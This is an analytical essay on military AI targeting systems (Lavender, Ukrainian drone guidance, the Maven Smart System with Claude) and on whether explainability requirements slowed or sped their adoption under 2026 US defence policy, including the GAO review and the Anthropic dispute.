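| About 10% of those flagged were errors | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Says a listing alone cannot make anyone a target |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One anonymous officer | Says analysts must examine every target independently |

If the officers are right, the army approved Lavender for wide use because of its results. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked several hundred of the names it had selected and judged that 90% had links to Hamas. Officers could then act on its list without finding out why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that people treated mistakes "statistically".

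The sample was big enough to give a fair estimate. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 (90%) correct, the true figure was probably between 86% and 93%. But they counted a name as correct if the person had links to Hamas, which might include a police officer or a civil defence worker. One source said that the training data had included such people. Officers also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the 90% figure would not apply to the names this added. Even at 90%, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people flagged in error, and nobody outside the military knows how many of them it attacked.

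Sources told The Washington Post that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Reviewing 37,000 names would take 185,000 hours at five hours each, but only about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Much of the reported gain in speed therefore came from cutting the review, which the army could have done with any list. Two people told the newspaper that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Sometimes the only remaining check was whether the target was male, which would not reveal that a militant had given his phone to his brother.

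The military rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it used no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, it said that when the Gospel suggests a building, an analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion and any other relevant information, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of expected harm to civilians.

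The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The dispute about review is harder to settle. The written rules may well require what the military says they require, and some units may have ignored them under pressure. Fortune (2024) could not verify Abraham's unnamed sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

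Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information that had led to it, according to The Washington Post. This is closer to traceability than to explanation. An analyst might learn that a man had changed phones twice and shared a chat group with a suspect, but not how much each fact had added to the man's score. Senior commanders received less information, in reports that did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. One former official doubted that even those who wrote the reports knew which were which.

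One of the tools was easy to understand. To estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, a unit used phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. A soldier told the newspaper he was stunned by how crude this was, since it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. A building with 40 people at home would pass if only ten of their phones were on. The soldier understood what was wrong with the method, but his unit had orders to use it.

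The demand for these tools came largely from decisions about the war. The military was using up its stock of prepared targets, and Abraham's sources say it had also decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank. Analysts could not research tens of thousands of people individually. One officer said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, had already argued in a book that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets.

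### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine and Russia

In Ukraine, the best-known use of AI in attacks is much narrower. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone over a radio link, using video from its camera. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes within range of jammers near the target. With "terminal guidance", the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone into the vehicle even if the link is lost. Because the pilot has chosen the target, most of these drones are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. But the software can start tracking something beside the chosen vehicle, and by then the pilot may be unable to intervene.

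Skilled pilots are also scarce. Steering a drone into a moving vehicle by hand takes long practice, and each army hunts the other's drone crews. If software handles the final approach, a beginner can do more of the work.

Ukrainian drones reportedly hit their targets much more often with AI guidance. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, and predicted that AI guidance would raise the rate to about 80%. In March 2025 the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that it raised the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. A developer might count only drones that got close enough to lock on, for example, while an army counts every drone it launches. Crews may also save the guided drones for clear days and easy targets.

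A buyer doesn't need exact figures, however. Suppose a drone costs $500, guidance adds $100, and unguided drones hit 15% of the time. Each hit then takes 6.7 unguided drones on average and costs about $3,300. Guided drones would cost $800 per hit at a 75% hit rate and $1,500 at 40%, and they would save money at any rate above 18%. With savings like these, a commander has little reason to ask how the software follows a tank, though the calculation leaves out the harm done by hitting the wrong target.

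Despite this, guided drones were still rare in 2024. By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year out of nearly two million, or roughly 0.5%. Both armies also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect and which need no AI. Russia has fitted automatic tracking to some of its weapons, including versions of the Lancet loitering munition. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) points out that Russia also relies heavily on civilian AI models that anyone can download. It can therefore adopt AI without paying to develop the underlying models.

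In Ukraine, results at the front have partly replaced formal certification. The defence ministry still approves drones before buying them centrally, but much faster than before 2022. Units also get drones from volunteers and directly from manufacturers, who can revise the software within weeks when pilots complain. Under a scheme that began in 2024, units upload video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on equipment they choose, so a drone that works can win orders quickly.

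This is a poor test of safety because units have good reason to upload video of a burning tank, but not of a miss or a strike on a farmhouse. The videos can show that a drone sometimes works, but not how often it fails or what it hits when it does. Küsters and Conradie report that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data is also used to train targeting models in Delta, the country's command system. If the data under-represents mistakes, the models have less chance to learn from them.

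### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Texas Public Radio (2026) that the first algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Operators reacted with "fury and a lack of take up". One group of special operators disconnected the software, according to a review of the book in Lawfare.

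They came back to it with help from one of Maven's contractors. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong, yet Maven had reached over 60 sites by the end of 2018. That error rate would be intolerable in a munition, but an analyst can dismiss a false detection by glancing at the video, and finding a single hidden gunman may justify checking many false detections.

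Maven's main product is now the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the operator's screen. The image software draws a labeled yellow box around each object it finds. The operator can confirm the label, switch between sensors, and compare aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks these options, and the operator can order the strike from the same screen.

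The operator can therefore see where a detection came from and often check it against another sensor. CSIS doesn't mention a confidence score or any display of why the software chose a label. This information matters more for a building that looks like any other than for a tank in plain view. To nominate a target, Maven also combines public information with classified sources such as military intelligence databases (Defense One, 2026). An image can't confirm a database entry about who uses a building.

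Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. These users include allied and intelligence staff, so the totals are not counts of people who choose targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original cell. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing, not mistakes.

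*Point, click, destroy*, another account of Manson's book, reports that long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it was still making ten wrong detections in every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false alarms for people to dismiss. Maven's algorithms are now also in two weapons, a loitering munition called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash, that could find and attack targets on their own, without anyone looking at the video first.

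Maven's biggest test came in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. These figures cover the whole campaign and don't show how many targets AI nominated. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

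The system also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours* summarises a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A ranking is harder to check than a yellow box because no camera can show whether one headquarters matters more than another, and the model's written reasons may be unreliable.

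On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, had identified the school as a target. Their evidence is weak, consisting of a blog post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame". Others blame people who had failed to update a database. If they are right, the operator would have benefited most from seeing the date of the entry. An accurate explanation of the software's reasoning might only have confirmed that the building matched an out-of-date record.

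### Did users need explanations?

The simplest reading of these cases is that armed forces don't need explanations to adopt lethal AI. According to the officers, a sample of results was enough for Lavender to be adopted. Ukrainian units bought drones that hit their targets. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme with its own budget, and CSIS quotes him as saying this was needed to keep a "decision advantage". None of these decisions depended on anyone being able to explain why a network had produced a particular output.

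Adoption was not always quick, though. Maven took nine years to get from its first funding to permanent status, and its early years suggest that poor reliability held it back. Special operators unplugged it after it mistook a cloud for a bus, an error they could recognize without any explanation from the system.

The other interpretation is that source links, scores and logs partly substituted for an explanation. This is most plausible for Maven, where an operator who doubts a label can look at the video or call up another sensor. Such checks probably made the network's many false alarms tolerable. They also give a commander evidence to cite if a strike goes wrong, provided the system records what was on the screen.

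The case that explainability sped adoption is less convincing for Lavender. Analysts could open the data behind a prediction, but the reported surge in use came after the army had stopped requiring them to. Commanders who read intelligence reports couldn't tell which findings came from an algorithm, so source labels can't have persuaded them to trust the system. Labels might even have made them more cautious. Lavender's scores do seem to have helped adoption, but because they let officers adjust the number of targets. An officer who needed more could lower the threshold without knowing why one person scored 70 and another 80.

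Links and reviews may matter more to outsiders than to analysts. The IDF's public defence of the Gospel relies on the analyst's duty to examine the sources behind each suggestion. A tool that offered nothing to examine would be much harder to defend, so traceability may help keep a system politically acceptable even if busy analysts skim the evidence, as many participants in experiments on AI advice did.

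It is hard to find cases in which users limited a system because they could not understand it. In the American debate, Manson quotes a navy officer who wanted soldiers to train on Maven "as if [it] were a weapons system", according to The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*. Requiring that training would restrict who could use Maven, but the officer was concerned about its part in decisions to attack, not its opacity. Anthropic, a supplier rather than a user, refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

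The nearest case to an open rejection in Israel is in Unit 8200, where several officers had long worried that machine learning sped up decisions while concealing flaws, the Washington Post reports. An audit found that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer. The military expanded its use of AI despite the officers' objections. During the same years, the unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to the technology. Some of those most likely to object had already lost their posts, so the lack of open rejections in Israel is weak evidence that users were satisfied with the information they got from the systems.

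## United States policy since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the US Defense Department that military AI was a race and that "speed wins". The following months are a partial test of the rival claims about explainability. If testing, records and explanations mostly slow adoption, relaxing them should bring AI into lethal roles sooner, but if they mostly build trust, relaxing them should leave some commanders and operators unwilling to use the systems. The test is only partial because Hegseth relaxed other checks more clearly than explanation, and because a war, a far larger budget request and better models could also have affected adoption that year.

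### The January strategy

The sentence about testing in the Department of War strategy is ambiguous. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Nobody wants to eliminate data sharing or hiring, so Hegseth may have meant that officials should remove whatever holds up testing. But the phrase "other policies that inhibit" suggests that testing and certification are themselves the problem. The drone classifier might get more aircraft and crews for field trials under the first reading, and fewer trials under the second. The department's 2027 budget request fits the second reading better, because it would cut the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, according to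 Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It therefore can't waive the law requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress when it excuses an autonomous weapon from senior review. But most American rules on explaining or documenting military AI are department policy, including the 2020 principles, the testing manual and Directive 3000.09, and the strategy's wording would let the board waive them. The directive's senior review is arguably an exception, because the directive reserves waivers of that review for the deputy secretary of defense, who outranks the board. The department does not appear to have published the board's decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has tried to waive any of these rules.

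The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting up the board. Since August 2025 the same official has overseen the CDAO, which leads on Responsible AI. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. A team that wants to develop an autonomous munition therefore needs approval from an official who is also under orders to remove barriers.

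Hegseth made the 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that needs longer may lose the contract. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, so meeting the deadline would require ten a day from the day of release. That is easy when the trials use photographs in a laboratory but much harder when each is a planning exercise that occupies a staff for two days. The deadline affects lethal roles because Agent Network, one of the strategy's lead projects, is developing AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

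Funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. This could favour explanations even when they mislead users, since a persuasive heat map can raise both usage and errors. Measuring mission impact might correct for that, but only if officials count mistaken strikes as well as successful ones.

A passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefines Responsible AI as the political "objectivity" of models and their freedom from suppliers' usage policies. By 8 July, contracts for AI services had to include standard wording that allows "any lawful use". Until then, a supplier could block certain uses by forbidding them in its contract. The new wording leaves approval to the department's lawyers, and the American government holds that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement that anyone understand a weapon.

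Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, the 2022 Pathway or Directive 3000.09, though the CDAO must now bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The strategy does not criticise explanations or records, and parts of it could improve record-keeping. It gave the armed services and defence agencies 30 days to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data. Programme managers buying AI must also obtain enough documentation for another firm to connect its own software without the main contractor's help. An investigator could use such documents to learn how the classifier connected to the drone, but probably not who labelled the photographs.

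The closest thing in the strategy to a request for explanations is in its description of Project Grant, its deterrence project, which is meant to deliver "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This is weak evidence of demand for explainable AI, because the phrase could just as well refer to reactions from an adversary that planners can understand.

### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The policy has four pillars:

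| Pillar | Main instruction | Effect on the drone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment | Possibly fewer steps before it reaches the officer |
| Adaptation | Adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers | The network inside it might be one that anyone can download |
| Assurance | Make sure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Tests in normal and unusual conditions, and a way to correct it |
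| Accountability | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance | Very little, unless the drone films Americans |

None of the four terms under assurance requires a system to be explainable. Reliability has its usual meaning, and robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards chosen objectives. A supplier can do some of that by retraining the classifier on better photographs, without knowing how the network recognises a launcher.

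Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This restores part of traceability under another name, because officials can't monitor outcomes without some record of them. The memorandum also requires contracts or other means to prevent any company from materially modifying an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump said he was concerned that suppliers might disable or degrade a system in wartime. The rule would also give testers the notice they need when models change.

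NSPM-11 also supports testing more than the January strategy does. It calls for "rigorous" testing, an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and standard test methods for officials to review by early October. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must develop training that covers the limits of AI as well as its capabilities. A government that wanted only to remove checks would have had little reason to order any of this, so the milder reading of "blockers" can't be ruled out. However, a board that meets every month can waive requirements immediately, years before a test range could be ready.

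### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. On 24 July, Tan (2026) still described the update as a future event in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised directive was public by early December, though the department may have finished one and kept it internal. The published rules are still those of 2023, which require technologies and data sources to be "explainable by relevant personnel".

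The drafters of the revision could keep the explainability wording, since NSPM-11 does not forbid it. But the update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, and they might therefore replace "explainable" with "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". If they did, the autonomous munition's developers would have to prove that it performed well and that people could correct it, but a sceptical reviewer would lose the clearest grounds for refusing a weapon that nobody could explain.

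Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He was worried about the risks to American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force, and he asked how the department would limit them. He treated haste as a danger to the people using the weapons as well as to civilians near the target. If an army fielded an unreliable munition quickly, its own units might refuse to stand near it.

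The scope of the directive may matter as much as its wording on explanation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Mande, proposes that the directive cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Under its definition, a program would be an autonomous weapon if it received the classifier's labels, chose a target and sent the nearest armed drone without asking anyone, whatever drone it used. The paper also says the directive should reach any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Read literally, this might include the classifier on the officer's screen, which the formal definition leaves out because the officer still decides. The broader version would subject far more military AI to senior review under the explainability requirement.

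In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop", and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The first claim goes further than the 2023 text, which lets a weapon select and engage targets without further human action if the department approves it. The second is right about who is responsible, but an officer can hardly take responsibility for a label without some reason to trust it. The statement leaves open whether test results are reason enough.

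At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An explanation takes time to read, so it helps with this problem only if it shows the officer which few targets deserve a closer look.

### Congress and the record of a target's selection

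The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Autonomous weapons and military AI would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, adequate monitoring data, and records of "target selection data and logic". Liang adds that the bill would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

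Ordinary logs would cover the data. Recording the "logic" is easy for an air defence gun that follows written rules, but a neural network's logic may be millions of numbers that no person could follow. If officials accepted a copy of those numbers, the provision would in effect require traceability, but if they insisted on reasons a person could understand, it might keep opaque networks out of autonomous weapons.

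The draft would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, which would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it. But the senators largely endorsed the Pentagon's interest in lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, which suggests that they saw strict record-keeping as compatible with rapid adoption. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive.

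### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set the command's timetable. The department plans to choose a commander by 7 January and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, then according to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate whatever powers he already has.

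The approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. A similar cost calculation applies to guided drones in Ukraine, and it doesn't depend on explanation. Explanation could still be useful, because a single command that bought drones for every service could require one log format and one set of tests, letting a supplier make its case once instead of four times.

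The command won't be operating until late 2027, so it can't have caused any change in adoption yet. Meanwhile, Hegseth has tried to cut approval times directly for weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes a November memo that aims to shorten the process of buying and fielding them. These weapons would make a useful comparison later, since many have a narrow defensive task and a supervisor who can see the target.

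### GAO's October report

In its October 2026 review of Responsible AI, GAO took a view close to the Pathway's. GAO considers it critical that the department develop AI responsibly as it speeds up that development, so that warfighters can "quickly and confidently adopt it". The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was similarly responsible for speeding adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring while streamlining policy barriers. GAO did not compare systems that followed the guidance with systems that didn't, so its statement is an auditor's judgment about good management rather than a measured effect.

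The review shows that few people were doing this work. In 2023 the department authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026 only three of these posts were filled, and officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. There was therefore one person for every 126 uses, though not every use needs the same attention and the armed services have their own staff. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, adds that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April.

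Much of this neglect began before Hegseth's strategy. The department's Responsible AI council, which is meant to help the services share solutions, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The year 2025 therefore cannot serve as an example of strong assurance to compare with 2026.

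GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, one from each of ten services, agencies and commands. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance and support for tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
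| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The four unaligned projects continued, which is some evidence that the guidance was not serving as an approval step. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and weren't binding, though officials understood that they should follow them. Most projects had taken at least initial steps, and some were at an early stage. The totals don't show whether the officials working on target recognition were part of one of the four unaligned projects. GAO warns that ten projects can't represent the whole department.

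Teams that look for faults usually find some, so it isn't necessarily bad news that six teams found risks. The other four may have found none because they hadn't looked. It is more troubling that three officials didn't know about monitoring, since an update can make a model worse without anyone noticing.

The Air Force's answer was the most relevant to explainability. According to Bot Mutiny, it complained that its industry partners' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. It treated this as a difficulty in applying the guidance, and there is no sign that it rejected a model as a result. The Marine Corps had a more basic problem, because the Responsible AI tools weren't available on its classified systems, where much targeting work presumably takes place.

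The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO had already found that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it was reorganising.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February and March 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. It did not object to decision support, and Maven was using Claude in the war with Iran during the same period.

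The department excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law rather than answer the reliability argument with test results or agree to a narrower set of uses. It argued mainly that elected leaders and commanders should decide whether to accept the risk of a lawful use, and that a company should not be able to withdraw a tool that troops depend on. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the maker of an opaque model often knows more about its failures than any buyer, so ignoring the maker's warning discards useful evidence. Both arguments have merit, and neither depends on whether the model's decisions can be explained. A model whose decisions were perfectly explained could still make too many mistakes to control a weapon.

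On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one against Anthropic's challenge, leaving the exclusion in place (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case is about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a win for Anthropic would not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

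The dispute suggests that one supplier's refusal can do little to slow adoption when others offer similar models. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. NSPM-11 then ordered agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policy, though it allows exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that doubts a model's reliability now has a strong commercial reason to raise those doubts quietly, or to leave the decision to government testers.

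### Separating the causes

Adoption rose quickly on some measures. GenAI.mil, the department's site for commercial chatbots, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to a Pentagon official quoted in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. One use officials recommended was drafting reports for Congress, so the figure is very weak evidence of adoption in lethal roles. The site also opened a month before Hegseth issued the strategy. The count of 378 AI uses dates from a month after the strategy, too soon for the new policy to have produced most of them.

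More funding is a serious alternative explanation for any growth in AI weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested roughly $54 billion for it for 2027. If Congress grants only a tenth of that, the group's budget will still be 24 times the original. The war with Iran could also explain some growth. It began seven weeks after the strategy, and Maven became a permanent programme during the war's first weeks. Commercial models were also improving, so officers might have used the newest ones more often under any policy.

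The United States expanded military AI in 2026 while most of its central Responsible AI posts were empty and some projects did not follow its own guidance, so explanation and careful documentation are not necessary for adoption. This does not show that they slow adoption. There are no well-documented reports of American units rejecting AI in 2026 because they could not understand it, but this is weak evidence, because units that received new systems this year may not have found the faults in them yet.

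Each possible cause should leave a different trace:

| Possible cause of faster adoption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fewer approval steps | Programmes with waivers reached units sooner than similar programmes without them |
| More money | Programmes with large budget increases sped up, with or without waivers |
| War | Systems sent to the Iran war sped up more than similar systems that stayed at home |
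| Better models | Adoption rose after a new model arrived, and did not rise where units kept the old one |
| Explanation | Among systems with similar tasks and test scores, those with explanations passed reviews sooner or received more tasks |

A simple before-and-after comparison of delays could still mislead. Suppose that before 2026 an opaque classifier took 20 months to reach units and an explainable one took 16, and that extra money and the war then halved both times, to 10 months and 8. The explainable classifier would still arrive 20% sooner, so the drop in its lead from four months to two would not show that the new policy had made explanation less valuable. If both classifiers instead took 10 months after the change, explanation would no longer save any time, and the policy would be a plausible reason.

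The department already collects some of the necessary data. Under the January strategy, the CDAO must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report every month. It could add to those reports whether each system provides explanations, which approval steps it passed and whether the board waived any. The Marine Corps may provide a natural experiment if Responsible AI tools reach its classified systems in 2027. Researchers with clearance could then compare its approvals before and after the change with those of a service that already had the tools.

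Researchers would also need to know what went wrong, and records of delays and usage don't show that. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help if units had a reason to report hitting a lorry by mistake as readily as they report destroying a launcher.
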